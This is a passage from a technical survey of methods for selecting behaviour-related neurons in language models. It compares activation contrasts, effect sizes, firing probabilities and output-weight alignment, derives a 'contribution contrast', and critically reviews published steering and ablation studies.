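where $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations of the neuron's activation within the two sets.

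The table compares three invented neurons. The fifth column shows how much more often each neuron's activation is positive on text with the behaviour, assuming normally distributed activations.

| Neuron | Mean with / without the behaviour | Standard deviation | $\Delta$ | Difference in firing | $d$ | Mean changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 / 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8 points | 0.25 | No |
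| B | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 16 points | 2.00 | No |
| C | 0.05 / −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 47 points | 1.25 | Yes |

The raw difference ranks A first and B second, while Cohen's $d$ ranks B first and A last. If the neurons had identical output weights, A would change the residual stream five times as much as B on average. But A's activation on a single text would be very weak evidence of whether the text shows the behaviour, while B's would usually be enough to tell. The raw difference is therefore closer to a measure of contribution, and $d$ is closer to a measure of how well the neuron detects the behaviour.

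In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected neurons for each of the Big Five personality traits. They gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 questions with a description of someone high in the trait and 1,000 with a description of someone low in it. They kept neurons with $|d|$ above 0.8 whose raw difference in activation between the two sets was also in the top 0.5% of their layer. This left about 72 neurons in each of layers 12 to 31.

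The effect-size cutoff had very little effect on which neurons were selected. In layer 12, 21% to 41% of neurons passed it, depending on the trait. In the two cases that the researchers examined for noise, over 96% of the neurons with the largest raw differences also had $|d|$ above 0.8, so ranking by raw difference alone would have given nearly the same list. The researchers lowered the cutoff to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saying its activation differences were weaker. But in the first layer they used, a larger share of neurons had $|d|$ above 0.8 in Qwen than in LLaMA.

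To edit a trait, Zheng and colleagues added $\gamma\Delta_i$ to the activation of each selected neuron. At $\gamma=1$, Qwen's average trait score, judged by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 5.99 to 8.89. In LLaMA, selecting 3% of neurons instead of 0.5% raised the trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68, but lowered fluency from 9.33 to 7.78. This fits the idea that a few neurons produce most of the effect. However, the edit changes each selected neuron's activation in proportion to $\Delta_i$, so the top neurons may have had more effect just because their activations were changed more.

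A significance test does not solve the problem of choosing a cutoff. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that separate original prose from AI-written prose, reports both $d$ and a t-test for each of 98,304 neurons. With $n$ texts in each set, the two are related by

$$t_i=d_i\sqrt{n/2}$$

so they rank the neurons identically. The paper uses a significance threshold of about $10^{-8}$, to allow for the number of neurons tested. With 1,000 texts per set, a neuron would pass with a $d$ of only about 0.26. A large dataset makes even small differences significant.

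With a small dataset, unrelated neurons can score high by chance. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* searches for neurons using eight messages, each with one guarded and one eager reply. If we treat the 16 replies as independent and assume normal noise, roughly 600 unrelated neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B would have a $|d|$ above 2. Eight pairs may be enough to find candidates for an intervention test, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a neuron is related to the behaviour.

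Dividing one activation by another is much less reliable than subtracting. D'Souza used StereoSet, a dataset of sentences that each end in a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated word, and scored each coordinate by

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereo}}}{a_{\text{anti}}}+\frac{a_{\text{stereo}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right)$$

The largest ratio for an MLP output was about 700,000, but even a weak response can produce a ratio that large, since 0.07 divided by 0.0000001 is 700,000. D'Souza then set each of the top 100 MLP coordinates to zero, one at a time. The likelihood of the stereotyped ending fell by only 0.03% on average and rose in 41% of cases. Redundancy may explain some of this, as with the six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found, but a score that becomes huge whenever its denominator is close to zero would be a poor guide anyway.

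### Firing probability and changes of sign

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, ignore the size of the activation and count how often it is positive. Their method, ValueLocate, scores a neuron by

$$\delta_i=p_i^+-p_i^-,\qquad p_i^\pm=\frac{1}{|R_\pm|}\sum_{r\in R_\pm}\mathbf 1[\bar m_i(r)>0]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (They sum over tokens instead of averaging, but this doesn't affect the sign.) The score favours neurons that switch between positive and negative, like neuron C in the table. If a neuron's activation rises from 5 to 50 and is positive on every text, its score is zero.

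Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas and 640 descriptions of people who hold a value from one of Schwartz's four broad domains, or its opposite. The model being studied answered the questions in the role of the person described. The researchers selected neurons with $\delta_i$ beyond ±3%, which was less than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because this cutoff kept the effect of editing relatively high without much loss of text quality.

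A difference of three percentage points could still be noise. The dataset has about 3,750 questions per domain. If each set contained that many independent prompts, the firing rate of a neuron that fires on half of them would differ between the sets by three points or more about 1% of the time by chance. Using the same questions in both sets would reduce the noise, but some of the neurons near the cutoff could still have been selected by chance.

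To strengthen a value, the researchers multiplied the activations of neurons with positive scores by $1+\gamma\delta_i$, with $\gamma=2$, and set any positive activations of the opposing neurons to zero. A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratings for the four domains were between 4.08 and 4.68 after this edit and between 1.20 and 2.30 after the reverse edit. The pattern was similar in three other models.

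The effect also grew as the number of selected neurons edited increased from 10 to 50, while editing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing the multipliers. If the random neurons kept their own $\delta_i$, which would be close to zero for most of them, the multiplication would hardly have changed their activations.

Comparing firing probabilities doesn't always select a small group of neurons. According to Zheng and colleagues, an earlier method, NPTI, also compares them and selects more than 20,000 neurons per personality trait in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, nearly 5% of the total. Editing these neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75% by an average of 16 points for high-trait edits and 41 points for low-trait edits. Editing Zheng and colleagues' much smaller selection lowered it by 10 and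 5 points, respectively. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller selection, because its average trait score at the strength used for that test was 8.02, against 9.43 for NPTI.

Instead of counting positive activations, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, require the average activation to change sign:

$$\mu_i^+\,\mu_i^-<0$$

They then rank the remaining neurons by $|\Delta_i|$ and keep the top 50. In a gated model, each of these neurons on average adds its output weights in one condition and subtracts them in the other. The filter drops a neuron whose average activation goes from 2 to 10, even though its output changes far more than that of a neuron going from −0.5 to 0.5. This filter would make less sense for GPT-2, whose activations never fall far below zero.

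Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that separate correct from incorrect reasoning. They averaged activations over each whole solution and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems. They then added a multiple of $\Delta_i$ to the chosen neurons of Qwen3-1.7B whenever a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. The table gives their accuracies on AIME, a mathematics competition, as numbers of problems solved.

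| Test set | No steering | Top 50 by $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | Top 50 with a sign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 (23 problems) | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| AIME-25 (22 problems) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| AIME-Extend (150 problems) | 71 | 76 | 79 |

The reported gains of 13 and 14 percentage points on the two smaller sets therefore amount to three problems each. The sign filter itself accounts for one, two and three extra problems, which is too few to show that it helps. Steering raised accuracy by about one point on AIME-24 and AIME-25 in a separate test of a 4B model, which used random sampling and averaged four runs. The method may well improve reasoning a little, but these results are weak evidence that a change of sign identifies better neurons.

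### Differences other than the behaviour

An activation contrast includes every consistent difference between the two sets of text. We can think of it as

$$\Delta_i=\beta_i+\kappa_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is the neuron's response to the behaviour, $\kappa_i$ its response to anything else that differs consistently, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. More data shrinks the noise but leaves $\kappa_i$ as it was.

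The subject of the text is an obvious source of $\kappa_i$. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons per layer for questions on different subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons, but in layers 15 and 25 dissimilar subjects shared far fewer. If toxic texts were mostly about politics and harmless ones mostly about cooking, many middle-layer neurons would show a contrast unrelated to toxicity. Most of the neurons Su and colleagues found were also in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32, so we can't tell from their location alone whether they respond to values or to subject matter.

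Style is harder to control. Su and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use the value's name or keywords in the descriptions, a sensible way to stop neurons from scoring highly just for responding to a word. But they also prompted the model to adopt the described person's tone and attitude, and told it that spelling and grammar weren't important. Someone who loves excitement and someone who avoids it may write differently, so a neuron that responds to informal writing could be mistaken for a neuron for openness to change.

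*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* uses more closely matched pairs, in which both replies answer the same message under the same character prompt and are about the same length. But in the example about meeting again, the eager reply contains an exclamation mark and a question, while the guarded one has neither. With only eight pairs, a neuron that responds to punctuation could easily rank near the top.

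Dong and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which removes differences in subject almost entirely. The solutions can still differ in length or in how hesitant they sound. They found that steering had no consistent effect on output length. Solutions to AMC-12, another mathematics competition, became about 8% shorter, while answers to HumanEval, a set of coding problems, became about 12% longer. This makes it less likely that the chosen neurons simply control length, although a neuron can respond to length without controlling it.

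A third set of texts can help separate the behaviour from other factors. D'Souza used unrelated words for this purpose, since both stereotyped and unrelated words can be surprising in context. A researcher could control for style in the same way, by writing formal and informal versions of texts that express the same value and discarding the neurons that respond strongly to the change in style.

### Choice of tokens and layers

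Even with perfectly matched texts, the ranking depends on which tokens are averaged. Suppose the behaviour raises one neuron's activation by 4 at the last token of a 200-token response and nowhere else, and raises a second neuron's by 0.2 at every token. The first neuron's contrast is 20 times the second's at the last token, but a tenth of the second's (0.02 against 0.2) when averaged over the whole response.

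The last token of the prompt is a reasonable place to record behaviours that are determined before the model starts to answer, which may include refusal. Zheng and colleagues also recorded there, after a template that was identical in both sets. The identical template prevents differences in the final word from affecting the score, but recording before the answer means that they never measured the neurons while the model was expressing the trait. For behaviours that develop over a response, such as careful reasoning, an average over the whole text seems more suitable.

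There is little direct evidence on how much the choice of tokens matters for neurons. Dong and colleagues also selected neurons with a probe trained on last-token activations. When those neurons were steered, the model solved one problem fewer on AIME-24 and two more on AIME-25 than it did without steering. On AMC-12, it solved 67 of 91 problems, compared with 64 using their own method. But the probe differed from their method in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of token choice. The choice clearly can matter for directions, since Han and colleagues found that directions from the last five tokens steered Llama the wrong way.

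Ranking neurons from all layers together by raw difference adds another bias. If one layer's activations are typically ten times larger than another's, its neurons will tend to have larger differences even if they are no more closely related to the behaviour. Dong and colleagues found their neurons mostly in the middle and later layers and connected this with earlier findings on multi-step reasoning, but a difference in activation size could produce the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking neurons within each layer, but every layer then supplies the same number of neurons, including layers that may have little to do with the behaviour. Standardising the differences removes the bias without fixing the number of neurons per layer, although it favours neurons that detect the behaviour reliably over those that contribute a lot to it.

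### Triggers missing from the data

An activation contrast can only find neurons that respond to something in the texts. A neuron that fires only on French insults will show no contrast in an English dataset, however much it contributes to toxicity in French. A weight score could still find it, which is one of the best reasons to look at weights.

Using pairs of right and wrong answers restricts the data to problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. For a pilot study, Dong and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each AIME problem from the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only the problems with exactly four right and four wrong, which left 15 of 60. They acknowledge that such pairs are hard to obtain for very weak or very strong models. Still, neurons chosen from the 15 AIME problems worked about as well on coding benchmarks as neurons chosen from coding problems.

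Su and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both used role-play prompts that told the model what kind of person to be, so their contrasts cover prompted expression of the behaviour. A neuron that serves only what Han and colleagues call intrinsic expression might not stand out in these data.

The balance of the dataset can also determine what a search finds. In D'Souza's data, race and profession made up 84% of the examples and 83% of the top 200 MLP coordinates. Gender made up 12% of the examples and 14% of the coordinates, and religion made up 4% and 3%. D'Souza attributes the imbalance among the coordinates to the dataset, and the close match suggests that the ranking mostly reflected how many chances each category had to produce an extreme ratio.

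The activation contrast ignores the direction in which a neuron writes, so even with better data it can't distinguish two neurons that fire identically but write in different directions. Distinguishing them requires their output weights, which can be included, for example, by multiplying $\Delta_i$ by $v_i\cdot\hat b$.

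## When the two scores agree

The contribution contrast multiplies a neuron's activation contrast by its dot product with the unit behaviour direction:

$$C_i=\Delta_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat b)$$

The product of a neuron's activation contrast and its weight score measures how much further the neuron moves the residual stream along the direction, on average, when the text shows the behaviour than when it doesn't. The product is zero if either score is zero, so a neuron can rank high on one score and still contribute nothing to this difference.

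### Deriving the contribution contrast

The formula follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. For a response $r$, the averaged stream after layer $k$ is

$$\bar a(r)=\bar e(r)+\sum_{l\le k}\bar A_l(r)+\sum_i \bar m_i(r)\,v_i$$

where $\bar e(r)$ is the average token embedding, $\bar A_l(r)$ is the average output of attention layer $l$, and the last sum runs over every neuron up to layer $k$. A neuron's output weights are the same at every token, so averaging over tokens affects only its activation.

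Now average over the responses that show the behaviour, do the same for those that don't, and subtract. The output weights again come through unchanged. Taking the dot product with $\hat b$ gives the change along the behaviour direction:

$$\hat b\cdot(\bar a^+-\bar a^-)=\hat b\cdot\Delta e+\sum_{l\le k}\hat b\cdot\Delta A_l+\sum_i\Delta_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat b)$$

The first two terms come from the word embeddings and from attention, and the last is the sum of the neurons' contribution contrasts. Fixed bias terms, which GPT-2 has, cancel in the subtraction. The embedding term also cancels if the researcher records both sets at the same final token, as Zheng and colleagues did by using an identical template.

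This equation is exact if the stream and the activations come from the same responses and the same tokens. It doesn't hold if $\Delta_i$ comes from the last token and the direction from an average over the whole response, or if Cohen's $d$ or a firing probability replaces $\Delta_i$. It also covers only direct effects, so if a neuron changes what later neurons do, that change counts toward the later neurons.

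The product also removes the two problems that gated neurons cause for the separate scores. Rescaling a neuron's weights or flipping their signs changes both factors, but the changes cancel in $C_i$. A positive $C_i$ therefore always means that the neuron pushes the stream further towards the behaviour on text that shows it.

### A worked example

The table gives six invented neurons.

| Neuron | Length of output weights | Cosine with direction | Mean activation with / without the behaviour | $\Delta_i$ | $v_i\cdot\hat b$ | $C_i$ |
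|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| E | 1 | −0.50 | −0.1 / 1.2 | −1.3 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| F | 4 | 0.20 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The top three are B, C and A by cosine; D, A and E by the size of the activation contrast; and A, F and E by contribution. Only A appears in all three lists.

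B has the best-aligned output weights of the six but never fires. C adds 1.05 along the direction on every text, so removing it might well weaken the behaviour, but it explains none of the difference between texts with the behaviour and texts without it. D reacts more strongly than any other neuron but writes almost entirely in other directions.

Neuron E's output weights point away from the behaviour, so ranking by signed cosine would misleadingly put it last. On text without the behaviour, E pushes the residual stream away from the behaviour's direction by 0.60. On text with the behaviour, it nearly stops firing, so the net change is 0.65 towards the behaviour.

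F makes the second-largest contribution, but neither the cosine nor the activation contrast ranks it in the top three. Its cosine and change in activation are both modest, but its output weight vector is four times as long as the others'. Ranking by dot product instead of cosine would tie F with B for first place.

### How well one factor predicts the product

With real neurons, how well either score predicts the contribution depends on how much each factor varies from neuron to neuron. Taking logarithms of the absolute values turns the product into a sum:

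$$\log|C_i|=\log|v_i\cdot\hat b|+\log|\Delta_i|$$

Suppose the two terms on the right are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_W$ for the weights and $\sigma_A$ for the activations. Their variances then add, and the correlation between the log of the weight score and the log of the contribution is

$$\frac{\sigma_W}{\sqrt{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_A^2}}$$

The activation contrast has the same formula with $\sigma_A$ in the numerator. If the two spreads are equal, each score has a correlation of 0.71 with contribution. If activations vary twice as much as weights, the correlation is 0.45 for the weight score and 0.89 for the activation contrast. The two scores are uncorrelated in both cases because we assumed they were independent. Each score can therefore help predict contribution even when it doesn't help predict the other score.

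The shortlists are worse than you would expect from these correlations. If the logs follow normal distributions and activations vary twice as much as weights, the top 1% of neurons by weight score contains only about a tenth of the top 1% by contribution, and the top 1% by activation contrast contains about half.

It isn't obvious in advance which factor varies more. If output weights had equal lengths and random directions, the natural log of $|v_i\cdot\hat b|$ would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, because some dot products fall close to zero. Activation contrasts that followed a single normal distribution would have the same spread. But some neurons react much more strongly than others, which adds to $\sigma_A$. For $\sigma_A$ to reach twice $\sigma_W$, the typical size of the contrast would have to differ between neurons by a factor of about seven in either direction (one standard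 deviation). That seems possible in models where a few neurons fire very strongly, and anyone with both lists of scores can check.

The two scores also won't be independent in real neurons. In a gated model, neurons differ in how they split their scale between input and output weights, which makes the scores agree less. A neuron with long output weights can have a small contrast just because more of its scale is in those weights. The way researchers build the direction makes the scores agree more.

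### Agreement built into the direction

When the behaviour direction is a difference of means from the same texts, $\bar a^+-\bar a^-$ is $b$ itself, and its dot product with $\hat b$ is its own length. The derivation then gives

$$\lVert b\rVert=\hat b\cdot\Delta e+\sum_{l\le k}\hat b\cdot\Delta A_l+\sum_i\Delta_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat b)$$

The right-hand side must therefore be positive. Unless attention and the embeddings account for the whole length, the contribution contrasts also have a positive sum. Neurons that fire more on text with the behaviour therefore tend to write towards the direction, and neurons that fire less tend to write away from it, at least when weighted by the size of their contributions. The two scores agree to that extent whatever the behaviour is and however the model works.

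The two scores must agree when a behaviour depends on a few neurons, but they can disagree almost completely when it depends on thousands. Suppose $K$ neurons produce the whole direction, with equal contrasts and perpendicular output weights of equal length. Each then has an absolute cosine of $1/\sqrt K$ with the direction. With one neuron, the cosine is 1 and both scores rank that neuron first. With 100 neurons it is 0.10, which is still distinguishable from chance in Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,000 neurons it is 0.03, and about 20,000 unrelated neurons in that model would match it by chance.

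We can also ask how much agreement would appear if the output weights meant nothing at all. Take $N$ neurons with random output weights of equal length in $n$ dimensions, give them arbitrary activation contrasts with an average of zero, and build the direction from their outputs alone, so that $b=\sum_i\Delta_i v_i$. A neuron's dot product with $\hat b$ then has two parts:

$$v_i\cdot\hat b\approx\frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\Delta_j^2}}+\text{noise}$$

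where the output weights have length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The first part is there because the neuron's own output is one of the things that went into the direction. The correlation between the two scores, with their signs, comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+N}}$$

With random weights, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.47 for a direction built from the output of a single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions and 14,336 neurons). For a direction built from the first 15 MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation would be 0.11, and contributions from attention would lower it further. A correlation of 0.4 within one layer therefore doesn't show that the model's weights are organised around the behaviour, since random weights would give about the same figure.

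The neurons with the largest contrasts show the effect most strongly. In the single-layer case, a neuron whose contrast is ten times the typical size would have an expected cosine of 0.08 with the direction, more than five times the standard deviation of a random cosine. It would rank near the top on both scores even if its output weights had no special meaning.

Agreement between the two scores does not protect against bad data. If the toxic texts in a dataset contain more exclamation marks than the non-toxic ones, a neuron that responds to exclamation marks will have a large activation contrast. Its output will also contribute to the difference of means, which raises its weight score. Both scores will then be high because of punctuation rather than toxicity. Agreement is more convincing when the direction comes from one dataset and the activation contrast comes from another with different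 subjects and a different style.

On a second dataset, the terms sum to $\hat b\cdot b'$, where $b'$ is the difference of means for the new texts. This sum is still positive if the direction separates the new texts the right way on average. The same holds for a direction from a linear probe, since the probe's average output should be higher on text with the behaviour. So some agreement is built in whenever the direction works as a detector, but the total is smaller than with the difference of means from the same texts.

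The equation doesn't cover neurons after layer $k$. They don't contribute to the direction, so their contrasts don't have to match their alignment with it. If the two scores agree on these later neurons, that is better evidence that the model itself links the trigger to the output, though still imperfect, because the direction may mean something different in the layers where those neurons write.

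Some models, including Gemma 2, normalise the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the stream. The neuron then adds

$$\frac{m_i}{s}\,(\eta\odot v_i)$$

where $s$ is the root-mean-square size of the whole MLP output at that token, $\eta$ is a learned vector of gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The derivation still works if we use $\eta\odot v_i$ as the output weights and the average of $m_i/s$ as the activation. With the raw values, the terms no longer add up to the length of the direction, and even the cosine compares the direction with a vector that the neuron doesn't actually write.

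### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings by computing the ordinary correlation between the neurons' positions in each. For gated neurons, both rankings should again use absolute values. In the worked example, the rank correlation is −0.75 between the cosine and the activation contrast, −0.46 between the cosine and the contribution, and 0.59 between the activation contrast and the contribution. These six neurons were hand-picked to show disagreement, so the values don't indicate how well the scores agree in real models.

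A rank correlation over all the neurons in a model mostly reflects neurons that nobody would select. If 99% of neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour, their ranks are largely noise, and the correlation can be near zero even if the two scores agree perfectly on the top hundred neurons. The correlation can also be fairly high when the top neurons differ.

Researchers who want a shortlist should compare the shortlists. If each score selects $k$ of $N$ neurons, the number that two unrelated lists would share by chance is on average

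$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

because each of the $k$ neurons in one list has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, two lists of the top 0.1% (459 neurons) would share about 0.5 neurons by chance. Two lists of the top 1% would share about 46. With a top-15% cut-off like the one Han and colleagues used, unrelated lists would have 15% of their neurons in common.

An overlap can be well above chance and still show poor agreement. If two top-1% lists shared 92 neurons, the overlap would be twice the chance level and almost certainly not a coincidence, but 98% of each list would be missing from the other.

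The chance level also rises if both scores tend to select neurons from the same layers. If two lists of 459 neurons both came entirely from one layer of Llama, they would share about 15 neurons by chance instead of 0.5. A better baseline is the sum of $k_l k'_l/N_l$ over the layers, where $k_l$ and $k'_l$ are the numbers of neurons from layer $l$ in each list and $N_l$ is the total number of neurons in that layer. Counting by layer matters because large activations and strong alignment could both be more common in certain layers for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

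The Dice coefficient is a common way to measure the overlap between lists of different lengths. It divides twice the number of shared neurons by the total length of the two lists. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses it to compare the most influential neurons for two different texts, taking a fixed number from each layer, and the same formula can compare the lists produced by two scores. Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in at least one list and gives lower values. If two equally long lists share half their neurons, their Dice coefficient is 0.50 and their Jaccard index is 0.33.

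Overlap counts every neuron in a list equally, so it also helps to add up the contributions of the neurons in each shortlist. In the worked example, the top three by cosine account for 40% of the total contribution, the top three by activation contrast for 70%, and the top three by contribution for 94%. A score does badly on this measure only if it misses neurons that contribute a lot. The measure needs some care in real models, because negative contributions can push a shortlist's share above 100%.

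### Published comparisons

Direct comparisons of weight-based and activation-based scores are hard to find. The closest is an experiment by Han and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked neurons separately by the projection of their output weights, by how often they fire, and by a gradient-based score, which estimates how much a small change in activation would affect the output. They then steered the model with the top 100 neurons from each ranking, at the same strength, and compared how much each set raised scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

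Fixing the number of neurons is better than comparing groups of different sizes, but the test measures how well each list steers, and two lists could steer equally well without sharing a neuron. If steering multiplies activations, as in the researchers' main test, a neuron that hardly fires will have almost no effect, however well its output weights align. This puts the weight score at a disadvantage. Adding a fixed amount to every activation instead would remove that disadvantage.

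The same researchers' check on the weight-score cut-off gives some indirect evidence about agreement. When they kept the top 1% of neurons by weight score, 8.7% had automated descriptions with a recognisable connection to values, compared with 5.0% when they kept the top 30%. Making the filter thirty times stricter therefore less than doubled the share. Automated descriptions miss things, and a neuron can have a large activation contrast without a clear description. Still, these results suggest that the link between where a neuron writes and what makes it fire is real but weak, and that most neurons with the highest weight scores have no obvious value-related trigger.

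*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns behaviour directions into permanent changes to a model's weights. It builds a separate direction for each attention layer and each MLP layer by taking the difference of means of that layer's output. For an MLP layer, this direction is exactly $\sum_i\Delta_i v_i$, the case in which built-in agreement is strongest. A cosine with this direction already carries some information about activations.

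Their importance score is the cosine between the direction and a component's average output. For a single neuron with mean activation $\mu_i$, the average output is $\mu_i v_i$, and the score reduces to

$$g_i=\cos(b,\mu_i v_i)=\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\cos(b,v_i)$$

This is the ordinary weight score multiplied by the sign of the mean activation. The sign resolves the ambiguity of gated neurons, but the score doesn't depend on the activation's size.

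The score also sets the size of the edit. Working through their formulas for a single neuron, the output weights change by

$$\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}\;\hat b$$

where $\rho$ limits the overall amount of editing and $\alpha$ controls how many components escape it. Neurons whose cosine is smaller than $\rho\alpha$ stay as they are. The rest write further towards the behaviour at their average activation, whether they originally pointed towards it or away from it.

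Sun and colleagues compared this score with a version that isn't divided by the length of the average output. For a neuron, that version is $\mu_i(v_i\cdot\hat b)$, its mean contribution along the direction. They tested both on six models, two each for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and shorter reasoning. The reasoning results are the most relevant here, since most edits for the other two behaviours were to attention heads. The table gives the average length of the models' reasoning and their accuracy over four benchmarks. It also includes a variant that keeps the cosine but replaces the graded edits with a hard cut-off on the number of components.

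| Model | Score and rule | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Cosine, graded edits | 3,467 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mean contribution, graded edits | 21 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Cosine, hard cut-off | 6,506 | 47.6% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Cosine, graded edits | 4,445 | 72.1% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Mean contribution, graded edits | 17,338 | 0.5% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Cosine, hard cut-off | 4,356 | 71.6% |

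The version that includes activation size badly damaged both models. Over all six models, a combined measure of behaviour and accuracy fell from 0.427 to 0.039. This experiment can't show that activations make the score worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in scale between layers, which let the layers with the largest outputs dominate the editing. A score that is fifty times larger in one layer produces far larger edits there, even if it ranks the neurons within that layer perfectly.

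The hard cut-off supports this reading for one of the models. In Qwen3-4B, where the method edited only MLP neurons, changing only how it assigned edit sizes, while keeping the cosine, cut accuracy by 31 points. The same change made almost no difference in the other model. A fairer test would select the same number of neurons per layer with each score and edit them all by the same amount. Even then, mean contribution would still differ from the contribution contrast. For example, neuron C in the worked example has a mean contribution of 1.05 and a contribution contrast of zero.

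The cosine version worked as an editing method. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000 while accuracy stayed near 90%. So neurons with aligned output weights can be good places to edit. This doesn't show that they produce the behaviour in the unedited model, because the edit gives them new output weights.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, compared weights and activations by removing neurons instead of editing them. Using GPT-2 Large and ten hateful sentences, they switched off ten neurons at a time and measured the probability the model gave the correct last word. Removing the neurons with the longest output weights left this probability at 0.987. Removing those with the largest activations cut it to 0.007, and removing those with the largest product of the two left it at 0.396.

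The first result is unsurprising, since a long output vector has no effect if the neuron isn't firing. We can learn little from it about weight scores in the usual sense, because length ignores direction. The third result is more puzzling because the product is the size of the neuron's actual output, and we would expect removing the largest outputs to do more damage than removing the largest activations. With only ten neurons and ten sentences, a few unusual neurons could account for the difference. Direction could also account for it, because a large output may point in a direction that barely affects the next word.

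The test also counts any damage to the model as success. Kavuri and colleagues propose ranking neurons by how much switching them off changes the probabilities of hate-related words. Their method reduced the probability of the correct word to about 0.000005, which is lower than the 0.00002 that guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give. The model therefore probably lost more than its knowledge of hate speech.

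Evidence from outside the study of neurons seems at first to favour weights. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's internal state into many simpler directions. It tests whether one can predict how strongly a feature must be amplified before it changes the model's refusals. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with the refusal direction than those of features that were hard to steer. Across 73 features, the rank correlation between this alignment and the required strength was −0.45. How often features were active together added little to the prediction, although the paper warns that its set of texts was too small for that measure to be reliable.

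The contribution formula suggests why geometry would do well here. When researchers steer with a feature, they choose its activation, so its usual activation no longer limits how far it moves the stream. The effect at a given activation then depends on the direction in which the feature writes and on how later layers respond. Similarly, adding a fixed amount to a neuron's activation produces a direct change along the behaviour direction that is proportional to $v_i\cdot\hat b$. Restoring the activation to its average on text without the behaviour instead changes the stream by $-C_i$, so a weight score that predicts the effect of adding a fixed amount well may predict the effect of restoring the average badly.

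## Neurons with aligned weights that do little at inference

A neuron's output weights determine what it writes if it fires, but not whether it fires, how strongly, or with which sign. A neuron with a high weight score can be inactive on the relevant text, fire equally on all text, or have a negative activation, which reverses the direction it writes in. In gated models, its gate can also stay closed on the relevant text. All of these are common in real models, and the best-studied example is toxicity.

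### Silent neurons

A neuron that never fires, like neuron B in the worked example, contributes nothing, however well its output weights align with a direction. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of older models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, legal text, code and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. OPT uses ReLU, an activation function that gives exactly zero for any negative input, so these neurons added nothing to the residual stream.

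Nearly all of OPT's silent neurons were in the first half of the network. Han and colleagues' search for value neurons in Qwen2.5-7B also mostly covered the first half. Qwen has a different activation function, so the OPT figures may not carry over, but a search of early layers should at least include a check that the selected neurons fire.

Other neurons fire only on very specific input. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of the same word. For over 80% of these neurons, the output weights point away from the tokens that make them fire. One, for example, fires on forms of "weather", suppresses "weather" and promotes words like "patterns" and "conditions". A neuron could have output weights that favour insults but fire only on one unrelated word. If that word is missing from the toxicity dataset, the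 neuron will look dead.

How many neurons look dead therefore depends on the size and variety of the test set. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on a single example stayed inactive over all examples of the same task. There is a simple bound for the rest. If a neuron stays silent on $n$ independent tokens, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about $3/n$ of such tokens, because

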